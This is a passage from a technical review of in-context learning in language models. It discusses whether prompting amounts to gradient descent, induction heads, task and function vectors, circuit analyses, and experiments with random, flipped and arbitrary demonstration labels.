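$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert} - \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r'-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}$$

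Both contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is 1/4 even though $r$ and $r'$ are unrelated. That is higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. The exact figure depends on the size of the changes, but the problem is general. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The third measure has a similar weakness, because prompting and fine-tuning both start from the same attention weights. Deutch and colleagues therefore compared only the changes in those weights. They also ran both corrected measures on networks that cannot have learned any algorithm. Averaging their results over the five data sets they list gives:

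| Network | Attention outputs | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Untrained, except for token vectors and layer normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Completely untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

They conclude that untrained networks score at least as well as trained ones. This is true of the attention outputs, but on the attention weights the pretrained model scores clearly higher on average than the completely untrained one, though most of that gap comes from a single data set. Neither result is strong evidence that models learn to run gradient descent. The similarity in untrained networks may simply come from putting the same text through the same architecture.

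Deutch and colleagues also point out that information flows differently during in-context learning and fine-tuning. A layer's output in a forward pass depends only on the layers before it, but its gradient in fine-tuning also depends on the later layers, which turn that output into the prediction. A forward pass therefore has no direct way to apply that gradient to an early layer.

They tried a variant that avoids this problem. It makes a prediction from each layer's output, as if that layer were the last, and updates the layer using only the error of that prediction. Over six data sets, the variant raised average similarity from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights. These scores are still low, and the variant also made larger updates, which may account for some of the increase.

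All of this concerns gradient descent on the language model's own weights. In the regression studies described earlier, the claim is that the network uses gradient descent to improve a small linear rule that exists only in its activations. Deutch and colleagues stress that "gradient descent" refers to very different calculations in the two claims, and their negative results apply only to the first.

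### Are a language model's weights suitable?

Shen and colleagues object to both claims. They point out that language models do not train on uniform regression prompts, and they checked whether a real language model's weights look like those in the constructions.

In the von Oswald construction, the key and query matrices copy the inputs and ignore the answers, so nearly all their entries are zero. LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, represents each token by 4,096 numbers. If an input and an answer each take up 4,096 numbers, the matrices have 8,192 rows and columns but only 4,096 non-zero entries. More than 99.99% of their entries must therefore be zero, along with about 75% of the entries in the value matrix. Exact zeros are unlikely in a trained model, so Shen and colleagues counted entries below a small threshold and found far fewer than the construction requires.

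This rules out the constructed matrices as written, but it is weak evidence against the algorithm. A network that stores the same information along different directions of its vectors can do the same calculation with matrices that have no zeros. In two dimensions, for example, a matrix that keeps one coordinate and sets the other to zero has three zeros, and rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees makes all four entries one half. A language model could also use only a few of its attention heads for gradient steps, and an average over whole layers would hardly reveal this.

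A second observation has the same limitation. Shen and colleagues compared versions of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, saved between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps. The weights kept changing, but the model's accuracy with eight demonstrations barely changed. The researchers infer that a proof for one set of weights cannot explain in-context learning in real models. That is fair, but many sets of weights could carry out the same algorithm.

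### The argument from order

Shen and colleagues' most general argument uses the order of the demonstrations. They call an algorithm equivalent to in-context learning if two models always give the same output: the original model with the demonstrations in its prompt, and a model whose weights the algorithm has updated on those demonstrations, with only the query in its prompt. If the outputs always match, reordering the demonstrations must change both by the same amount. Full-batch gradient descent averages the loss over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. But reordering the demonstrations in a prompt does change a language model's answers. (The martingale test of Bayesian inference also turns on order.)

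This rules out exact full-batch gradient descent on the whole model, but not learners that process the examples one at a time. With the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 5) from the first worked example, one full-batch step of size 0.05 from a slope of zero gives a slope of 1.2. Taking a separate step for each demonstration gives 1.12 in this order and 1.10 in the reverse order. Deutch and colleagues make the same objection. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned their models one demonstration at a time.

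Shen and colleagues extend the argument to gradient descent on a small rule inside the model. There it is weaker still, because a language model's attention cannot look ahead. If two of von Oswald and colleagues' attention layers process the same two demonstrations under this restriction, the result depends on their order:

| | Slope after two layers |
|---|---|
| Every demonstration visible to every other | 1.80 |
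| No looking ahead, (1, 2) first | 1.90 |
| No looking ahead, (2, 5) first | 1.88 |

The layers take two exact full-batch steps only with full visibility. A model could also take gradient steps in some of its layers while other parts give more weight to the most recent demonstration.

Shen and colleagues did consider sequential methods. Using eight demonstrations from AGNews, a collection of news articles in four topics, they measured how much LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied over ten different orders. The probabilities varied considerably more with prompting than with fine-tuning, whether by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example or small batch, or by Adam. Two other models showed the same pattern, which makes it less likely that in-context learning closely matches either method. But the fine-tuning ran for up to 200 passes through the examples, with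 the results first measured after 20 passes and then every 20 after that, and its sensitivity to order fell as training went on. Fine-tuning for a single pass would be a fairer comparison, because a language model reads its demonstrations only once.

### Comparing the outputs directly

Prompting and fine-tuning can be equally accurate but differ in the rest of their predictions, so Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens under each method. If six of the ten are the same, the overlap is 0.6. They also compared the probabilities of the shared tokens. They tested LLaMA-7B on four classification data sets with one to eight demonstrations, fine-tuning either the whole model or the value matrix of one middle or late layer.

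Prompting and fine-tuning differed clearly in all these comparisons, and by more than two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. The gap was about as large in three smaller models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. Fine-tuning also needed far more examples to reach an accuracy comparable to prompting:

| Data set | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
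|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 42% | 69% |
| CB (inference) | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 49% | 75% |
| RTE (inference) | 36% | 65% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overfits a handful of examples, whereas a prompted model may recognise the task and use what it already knows about it. The low accuracy of fine-tuning is good evidence that prompting doesn't do the same thing as ordinary fine-tuning.

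The token overlap is harder to interpret because fine-tuned versions of the same model also had little overlap with one another when they differed in learning rate and length of training. A low overlap between prompting and one fine-tuned version could therefore reflect these training settings as well as the algorithm.

The tests on single value matrices don't settle whether there is an inner rule either. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the layer adjusts the stored answers and leaves its value matrix alone, so fine-tuning that matrix on the model's final output is only a rough substitute for that adjustment. Shen and colleagues note that they could not search every possible sub-model, and call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

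### A weight update for any context

*Learning without training* proves an equivalence that does hold for real transformer blocks, with softmax and without approximation. In a transformer block, the output of the attention layer goes into an MLP, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for the query alone and $a_C$ the output when the context $C$ comes first. The aim is to find a change $\Delta W$ that makes the MLP treat $a$ as it would have treated $a_C$:

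$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C$$

If $a$ is not zero, one solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying this by $a$ gives $W(a_C - a)$, because $a^\top a = \lVert a\rVert^2$, and adding $Wa$ gives $Wa_C$. The change has rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. It has the smallest sum of squared entries of all the matrices that satisfy the equation.

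For example, take $a = (1, 1)$, $a_C = (2, 1)$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both $Wa_C$ and $(W+\Delta W)a$ equal $(4, 1)$. In a standard block, a skip connection also carries the attention output around the MLP, and adding $a_C - a$ to the last bias vector corrects for that. Repeating the procedure layer by layer covers a whole transformer. *Learning without training* reports that the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million in a 10-layer network.

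The derivation doesn't depend on what the context means. If the word "table" repeated fifty times changes the attention output, a rank-one update reproduces the effect, just as one does for fifty useful demonstrations. The identity requires only that a matrix can map one non-zero vector to any chosen result, so it holds whether the context teaches the model a task or only confuses it. The paper itself says that its equations hold for any prompt and any weights, which includes random weights.

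The update also depends on the query, because $a$ and $a_C$ do. A learning algorithm would return one rule for all new inputs, but here each query needs its own $\Delta W$. Computing that $\Delta W$ requires the attention output with the full context, so the model can get the right answer without learning a rule.

Adding the context one token at a time gives a sequence of weight matrices, which the paper rewrites as gradient descent. Any sequence can be written this way. For example, the numbers 3, 7, 2 are gradient descent with step size 1 if the loss is $-4w$ at the first step and $5w$ at the second. The paper acknowledges this and treats the particular gradients, which measure how much each token changes the attention output, as the interesting part.

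It also makes claims that the identity alone doesn't support, based on small transformers trained on linear regression. As the prompt gained demonstrations, the implied weight updates reduced the error in much the same way as fine-tuning the MLP on those demonstrations, and the two sets of updates pointed in similar directions. This connects the updates with learning, but only in networks trained to do regression in context.

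The updates depend on the query, so a further experiment tested whether a single weight change could work across queries. For a fixed context, the researchers fitted one change to the updates for up to 100 queries, then tested it on 100 others. The more queries they used for the fit, the closer the network's answers with this change came to its answers with the full prompt. One fixed change can therefore stand in for the context, at least in a one-layer network on linear problems. But the researchers first had to run the network with the context on all the fitting queries, so the single change came from their fitting procedure rather than from the forward pass.

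### Training gradient steps to imitate prompting

In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) ask the reverse question. A model whose prompt says that Bob works at Best Buy can answer whether Bob works at an electronics store. They wanted one gradient step on the same sentence to have the same effect without the sentence in the prompt.

For a context $c$ and a question $q$, the step is $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla_\theta L(c, \theta)$, where $L$ is the usual next-token loss on the context. The researchers then trained the starting weights $\theta$ so that the updated model would satisfy

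$$P_{\theta'}(\text{answer} \mid q) \approx P_{\text{original}}(\text{answer} \mid c, q)$$

Training like this, which prepares a model to learn well from a later update, is called meta-training. They used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, and tested it on questions about text passages (SQuAD) and on continuing Wikipedia text (WikiText):

| How the model receives the context | SQuAD accuracy | WikiText accuracy |
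|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 87.7% | 43.0% |
| One gradient step, before meta-training | 47.3% | 29.1% |
| One gradient step, after meta-training | 58.6% | 37.2% |
| One low-rank gradient step, after meta-training | 72.0% | 38.3% |

Without the low-rank restriction, meta-training closed a little over a quarter of the gap to prompting on SQuAD and more than half of it on WikiText. The meta-training for these figures used the correct answers as targets, but Zhang and colleagues report extremely close results when the targets came from the prompted model.

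The second row is the most relevant to the idea that prompting is hidden fine-tuning. If reading a passage had the same effect as a gradient step on the model's weights, an ordinary gradient step should have come much closer to 87.7% without any meta-training. But the comparison covers only one step at one learning rate, and its contexts are passages of text rather than demonstrations. It also doesn't show whether the model does something like gradient descent in its activations.

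The imitation also generalized poorly. A model meta-trained on one passage at a time answered 39.6% of the questions correctly when it took in sixteen passages at once, compared with 42.6% for the model without meta-training. Meta-training on WikiText raised accuracy on SQuAD by less than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues expect longer training on more varied data to transfer better, but they lacked the computing resources to try it.

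## Which internal components carry in-context learning in language models?

A fairly small share of a language model's attention heads accounts for most of the in-context learning that researchers have been able to trace. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, and each head computes attention with its own query, key and value matrices. Some heads find an earlier passage like the current one and copy what came next. Others summarise the demonstrations in a vector that represents the task. To test whether a head matters, researchers ablate it, replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts, and check which abilities the model loses. Ablation gives more direct evidence than the similarity between prompting and fine-tuning, because it changes the computation itself.

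### How an induction head works

Suppose the input is "blue fox met blue" and the model should continue with "fox". An induction head can do this with help from a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the position after it:

| Position | Token | Information added by the earlier head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none |
| 2 | fox | comes after "blue" |
| 3 | met | comes after "fox" |
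| 4 | blue | comes after "met" |

At position 4, the induction head computes its query vector from the current token, "blue", and its keys from the added information. The best match is position 2, where the value encodes "fox", so the head makes "fox" more likely as the next token. Once "fox" is in the input, the same calculation at position 5 makes "met" more likely, so the two heads can repeat a passage of any length.

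The calculation works for any tokens, including random strings that never occurred in training. It therefore counts as a very simple learning algorithm. It uses pairs of neighbouring tokens as demonstrations and, when a token recurs, predicts the token that followed it before.

### The evidence in small and large models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models. They studied 34 transformers and measured in-context learning by how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference in log loss was below 0.15 nats (natural-log units) early in training, jumped to about 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives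 the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

Induction heads formed during the same period. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had appeared before. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then and an induction head would predict it again. Single-layer models never made the jump. They can't contain an induction head, because a token's key has no information about the token before it unless an earlier layer has put it there.

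Two things that appear together could have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. They let each head mix the key of every position with the key before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a trained number between 0 and 1. One layer is then enough to match on the preceding token. With this change, one-layer models did learn in context, and deeper models did so earlier in training. Ablation provided even stronger evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning disappeared with the induction heads.

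The researchers graded their own evidence, which gets weaker as the models get larger:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, partly correlational |
| They account for most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations of heads in its full-scale models, and it uses only about 15 saved versions of each from training. Other circuits that need two layers might also form at the same time as induction heads, and larger models have room for more such circuits.

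Olsson and colleagues also looked for induction heads that do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found one that helped with translation and another that matched lines by category. They tested the second on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These examples show that induction heads can match text that is similar but not identical. Because the examples were selected, they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on these heads.

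*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an ablation study of somewhat larger models than those above. Removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model still did better than chance, but much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. The role of induction heads in predicting sequences with repeated patterns is therefore well supported.

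### A vector that stands for the task

Literal copying can't complete "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", because the answer is not in the prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that the activations at the last arrow hold a compact representation of the task. Their test has three steps:

1. Run the model on the demonstrations, followed by a dummy query such as "Chile →".
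2. Save the vector at the last arrow from a middle layer.
3. Run the model on "Peru →" alone, replace the arrow's vector at the same layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.

The saved vector was computed with a dummy query, so it can't contain the answer for Peru. The second run has no demonstrations, so the later layers can get the task only from the vector. In the earlier notation, the first layers compute a summary $\theta = \mathcal{A}(D)$ from the demonstrations, and the later layers compute an answer $f(x, \theta)$ for any query $x$.

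Hendel and colleagues tried this with 18 tasks, including translation, antonyms and finding the next letter, on seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the vector, the models kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy they reached with demonstrations in the prompt. Without it, they reached only 10 to 20% on the same queries.

They also put demonstrations of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another:

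| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, nothing inserted | Accuracy on the inserted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capital letter | 92% | 77% |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The models mostly followed the vector, even though the later layers could still attend to the contradictory demonstrations. This is better evidence for a learned rule than the weight update in *Learning without training*, because a task vector also works for queries other than the one used to make it, while the weight update has to be different for every query.

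But these models had already learned French and the capitals of countries in training, so the vector may select a rule the model already has rather than contain the rule itself. When Hendel and colleagues converted vectors from LLaMA 13B into the tokens they most resembled, the top ten for the French-to-English vector included "English", and the vector for capitals produced "capital" and "cities". None of these words had been in the prompts. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), however, describes vectors that can steer a model even though this method fails to decode them.

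In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced a similar vector to a small number of attention heads. They recorded each head's average output on correct prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed the rule, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's function-vector score. The function vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' average outputs.

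Todd and colleagues found that these vectors also trigger the task in ordinary text that looks nothing like the original prompts. Adding two vectors combines their tasks to some extent. It is less clear how a model builds such a vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the demonstrations.

### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap. Still, a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score. Removing the strongest induction heads may therefore also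 remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of one kind while sparing the top 2% of the other, then tested the models on 19 language tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

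The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select these heads by their effect on answers after demonstrations, but select induction heads by their attention patterns. Yin and Steinhardt limited this advantage by testing on tasks they had not used to choose the heads.

They also repeated the experiment with Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads harmed performance on this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap was smaller in larger models. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, since induction heads help a model predict a long text from its earlier parts, while function-vector heads matter more for answering a query after ten demonstrations.

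### Sudden circuits and gradual ability

Across training checkpoints of seven Pythia models, induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their induction scores rise sharply and then level off. Function-vector heads appear around step 16,000 and strengthen slowly until the end of training. Accuracy with demonstrations starts to rise at about the same time as the induction heads appear, then improves gradually for the rest of training. Function-vector heads can't explain the early gains because they develop later.

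Many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and change during training, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculate that simple copying helps a model develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Testing this would require stopping induction heads from forming and seeing whether function vectors still develop. The timing of these changes is approximate because they analyzed only eight saved versions of each model.

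Olsson and colleagues point out that abilities which appear suddenly are a safety concern, because dangerous ones might appear suddenly too. They mention multi-digit addition as a known example, citing Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper among others. But the GPT-3 paper's curves of few-shot accuracy against model size compare finished models, whereas induction heads form at one point during each model's training. All the GPT-3 models should have passed that point early in training, so the formation of induction heads can't by itself explain why a large model can add numbers and a small one can't. Models of very different sizes also ended up with about the same score on Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning.

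Sudden changes inside the model could still produce gradual improvement. A task may need several circuits that form at different times, and averaging over 19 such tasks could turn many small jumps into a smooth curve. In small networks, in-context learning can also fade with further training after it has appeared.

### Words on an invented map

Prompts can also change how a model represents familiar words. *ICLR* (2025), short for "in-context learning of representations", arranged unrelated words on an invented map, such as a square grid. It then gave language models a random walk, which lists the words passed when moving repeatedly from a square to a randomly chosen neighbour. If "cup" and "moon" are neighbours, they often appear next to each other in the list. As the walk gets longer, the model's activation vectors for the words come to match the layout of the grid.

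Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced this result with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. One of their measures compares the distances between neighbours with the distances between all pairs of words:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose the map is a line, cup–moon–tax, and the vectors are single numbers. If they are 0, 1 and 2 in that order, $E$ is 2/6. If "moon" and "tax" swap values, $E$ rises to 5/6. Lower values mean a better match with the map.

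Lepori and colleagues then tested whether the models could use these maps. When the models continued the walk directly, they reliably produced a neighbour of the last word. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, a few formatting tokens later. Their activations matched the map about equally well in both cases.

Even continuing the walk does not require a map, because after a long walk the current word has usually appeared before, and an induction head can copy the word that followed it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which uses the same task to compare ways of building models, therefore marks the point in the walk where such copying becomes possible.

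In a second experiment by Lepori and colleagues, the prompt follows the walk with six or ten examples of a rule such as "answer with the word two squares below", and the model has to apply the rule to another word. This is harder to solve by copying because the two words in a correct pair never occur next to each other in the walk. The models reached about 40% accuracy on 4-by-4 grids and generally struggled on other maps. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, so they could infer the rule from an explicit map. The word vectors also matched the map less well in the examples than in the walk, which may be part of the problem. Closed reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, had limited success and were still unreliable.

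Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, also distinguish between representing information and using it. In a Qwen, a Mistral and a Llama model, they changed only the rule in a prompt, recorded the resulting difference in activations, and added that difference back while the model processed the altered prompt. This restored the original behaviour 98% of the time on average, compared with 8% for a control without the rule's content. The same procedure for a passage of factual evidence succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 34% for the control. The activations therefore contain usable information about the prompt. Chen and colleagues argue that a model can still fail to use this information if its influence is too weak at the few tokens that decide the answer.

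### A lookup with a gate

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give the most detailed account so far of how such parts work together. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on sentences from two classes, such as pleasant and unpleasant experiences, labelled "foo" and "bar". The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to get their meaning from the demonstrations. In Qwen, the circuit works roughly as follows:

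1. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the vector at the label that follows it. This position now holds both the class and the label.
2. Other heads work out the class of the query sentence.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare the query's class with the stored classes and copy the labels that match.
4. Later layers turn the copied labels into a prediction, while about two dozen heads counteract a tendency to repeat the most recent label.

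Gao and Gao tested these steps with pairs of prompts that differ in one place, copying activations from one prompt into the other. They measured the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The main results, mostly from Qwen and from several sets of prompts, were:

| Intervention | Change in nats |
|---|---|
| Swap one demonstration's sentence for one of the other class | −2.87 |
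| Copy only the changed keys at the labels, in layers 21–29 | −2.35 |
| Swap the sentence for another of the same class | +0.08 |
| Remove 20 of the heads that copy matching labels | −0.74 |
| Remove 20 random heads from the same layers | +0.02 |
| Remove the 24 heads that counteract the latest label | +1.39 |

The first three rows are good evidence that the keys at the labels carry the sentence's class and little else that affects the answer. When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, the effect went through the values instead.

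The gate controls whether the copying heads attend to the labels. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so its attention must always go somewhere. When there is nothing useful to copy, these heads put much of their attention on the first position in the prompt, known as an attention sink. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect whether any label has appeared twice. If a label has, a signal at the query lowers the sink's score, and more attention goes to the labels.

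The gate helps explain why repetition matters in this task. The model found the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. When Gao and Gao added the gate signal to prompts without repeated labels, attention on matching labels relative to the sink rose by a factor of roughly 6 to 38 in three of the strongest copying heads. Random signals of the same size had almost no effect.

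A gate makes sense for a language model because most text contains no labelled examples and copying a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. To test this explanation, Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch. No gate formed when looking up the label always gave the right answer. They then made the answers unpredictable whenever no label was repeated, so repetition was the only sign that the lookup would work. Four of five networks learned this version, and all four developed a gate.

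Parts of this account have weaker support. Only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on Qwen's answers passes through the queries of the copying heads, and Gao and Gao could not identify the routes for the rest. In the other two models, removing the early detectors weakened the gate signal but did not have the expected effect on the answers. The gate is also much less selective in Llama, which still gave a label on 67% of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen.

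The circuit is also less compact than the four steps suggest. When Gao and Gao kept only 79 heads and the late MLPs active at the query, Qwen retained about 60% of its preference for the right label. Matching the intact model took 189 heads, about a sixth of its total, and no single head was essential.

### Is there an optimiser?

Ablations and swapped activations give good evidence of components for matching, for copying and for retrieving a task. None of these studies identifies an iterative optimiser inside a pretrained language model, and Gao and Gao write that no step in their circuit resembles a gradient update.

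These copying heads produce a mixture of labels, weighted by how well each demonstration's class matches the query's. This has the same mathematical form as Dragutinović and colleagues' single gradient step. But unlike an iterative optimiser, the circuit does not measure the errors of a provisional rule and use them to improve it.

That is only weak evidence against optimisers in language models, since naming capitals and sorting sentences into two classes do not require an optimiser. A regression prompt, such as the earlier one with a least squares slope of 2.4, would be a better test. If an experimenter found an estimate of the slope in a middle layer and overwrote it with 3, the later layers of an optimiser should move it back towards 2.4, whereas a model that had already finished its calculation would use 3.

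Gao and Gao's circuit learns something new from the prompt, because nothing in training links "foo" to pleasant evenings. But it can attach a label only to a class that the model already represents in a suitable form. For some features, such as the third letter of a word, the models never learned the labels, however many demonstrations they received. Writing the missing class information into the label positions by hand raised accuracy from 50% to 71%, so the rest of the circuit could use that information once it was present.

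## Do examples teach a language model a new task or identify one it knows?

Examples can do both. When the task is familiar, such as judging whether a film review is positive, even wrongly labelled examples help, so part of the benefit of examples must come from showing the model which task to do. Models can also learn labelling rules that their training text can't have contained, and larger models have generally been better at this. To separate the two effects, researchers have mostly altered the labels in the prompt and checked how the model's answers change.

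### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put 16 demonstrations in each prompt and replaced their answers with random ones from the same set of labels. A review that calls a film dull might be labelled "positive", for example. Random labels contain no information about the rule, so a learner that relied on them alone would do no better than chance.

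The models' scores fell by an average of only 2.6 percentage points on 16 classification data sets and 1.7 points on 10 multiple-choice ones. The six models ranged from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Min and colleagues also made every label wrong. In three of the four cases they describe, the demonstrations kept 92 to 100% of their benefit. In the fourth, the score dropped by nearly 10 points but was still better than with no demonstrations.

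Other changes to the prompt usually lowered scores more. Replacing the demonstrations' inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points for most of the models. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. The demonstrations therefore seem to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers are possible. This fits task recognition, and the function vectors described earlier are a plausible mechanism for it.

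MetaICL, one of the six models, lost less than one point with random labels, even though its extra training on tasks laid out as demonstrations should have made it better at learning from them. Min and colleagues infer that this training encouraged it to ignore how inputs and labels were paired. That is plausible if recognising the task was usually enough to answer the training prompts.

### Flipped and arbitrary labels

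A model can sensibly ignore random labels because they contain no new rule to follow, but consistently reversed labels do contain one. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the demonstration labels in six two-way classification tasks, for example by swapping "positive" and "negative", with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored the answers against the normal labels, so a model that followed the reversed rule would score below 50%.

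The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when the labels in its examples were reversed. If it had reversed all its answers, it would have scored 9.7%. Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters, fell as low as 31%. Smaller models mostly stayed above 50%, and even the largest GPT-3 model only dropped to about chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that models gain the ability to override what they learned in training as they get larger.

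The evidence that model size is the cause is uneven. OpenAI had not published the sizes of several models, so Wei and colleagues had to assume how they ranked by size. Those models may also have differed in training. The PaLM models are a better comparison because all three sizes had the same training data and procedure.

Instruction tuning made PaLM worse at following reversed labels. The tuned versions never scored clearly below chance, even when every label was reversed. But tuning helped when the labels were "foo" and "bar", raising the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model by 9.6 points. Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthens both the use of familiar label meanings and the learning of new ones, but strengthens the use of familiar meanings more.

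Arbitrary labels like these don't conflict with what the model already knows, and large models lost little accuracy when given them instead of the normal labels. Some tasks still needed a very capable model. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM did about as well as chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and clearly better at 540 billion.

### Measuring recognition and learning separately

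Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used random and arbitrary labels to measure the two abilities separately. They define pure task recognition as the case where pairing makes no difference:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Suppose a prompt labels the review "a delight" positive and "a bore" negative. Swapping the labels changes which label goes with which review but keeps the same reviews and labels, so a model that only recognises the task should make the same prediction for the next review.

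In their random-label condition, a model can only recognize the task. In their arbitrary-label condition, the labels are numbers, letters or symbols and the prompt doesn't describe the task, so the model has to learn it from the pairs. Because even the label "0" had a negative connotation for the models, the researchers drew a new assignment of labels to classes for every prompt.

They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification data sets. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat across model sizes and numbers of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 percentage points with eight randomly labeled demonstrations. With arbitrary labels, small models gained almost nothing from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as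 well with arbitrary labels as with normal ones.

Pan and colleagues' results help explain Min and colleagues' findings. Most of the models Min and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and at that size, recognizing a known task accounts for most of the benefit of demonstrations. In larger models given more demonstrations, the performance gap between correct and random labels widens.

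But success with arbitrary labels may still involve recognizing a task the model already knows. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might map the labels back to a concept from its training, so that "1" comes to mean "positive". Gao and Gao's circuit does much the same, attaching "foo" to a class that the model already represents. Accuracy with arbitrary labels also rose less on sentence inference than on sentiment, as one would expect if the model has to attach the labels to a distinction it already makes.

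*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the abilities to recognize a known task and to learn a new one compete during pretraining, and that models with more of this competition are worse at in-context learning. Adaptively combining two small models let them outperform a single model more than twice as large.

### Labels matter more than accuracy suggests

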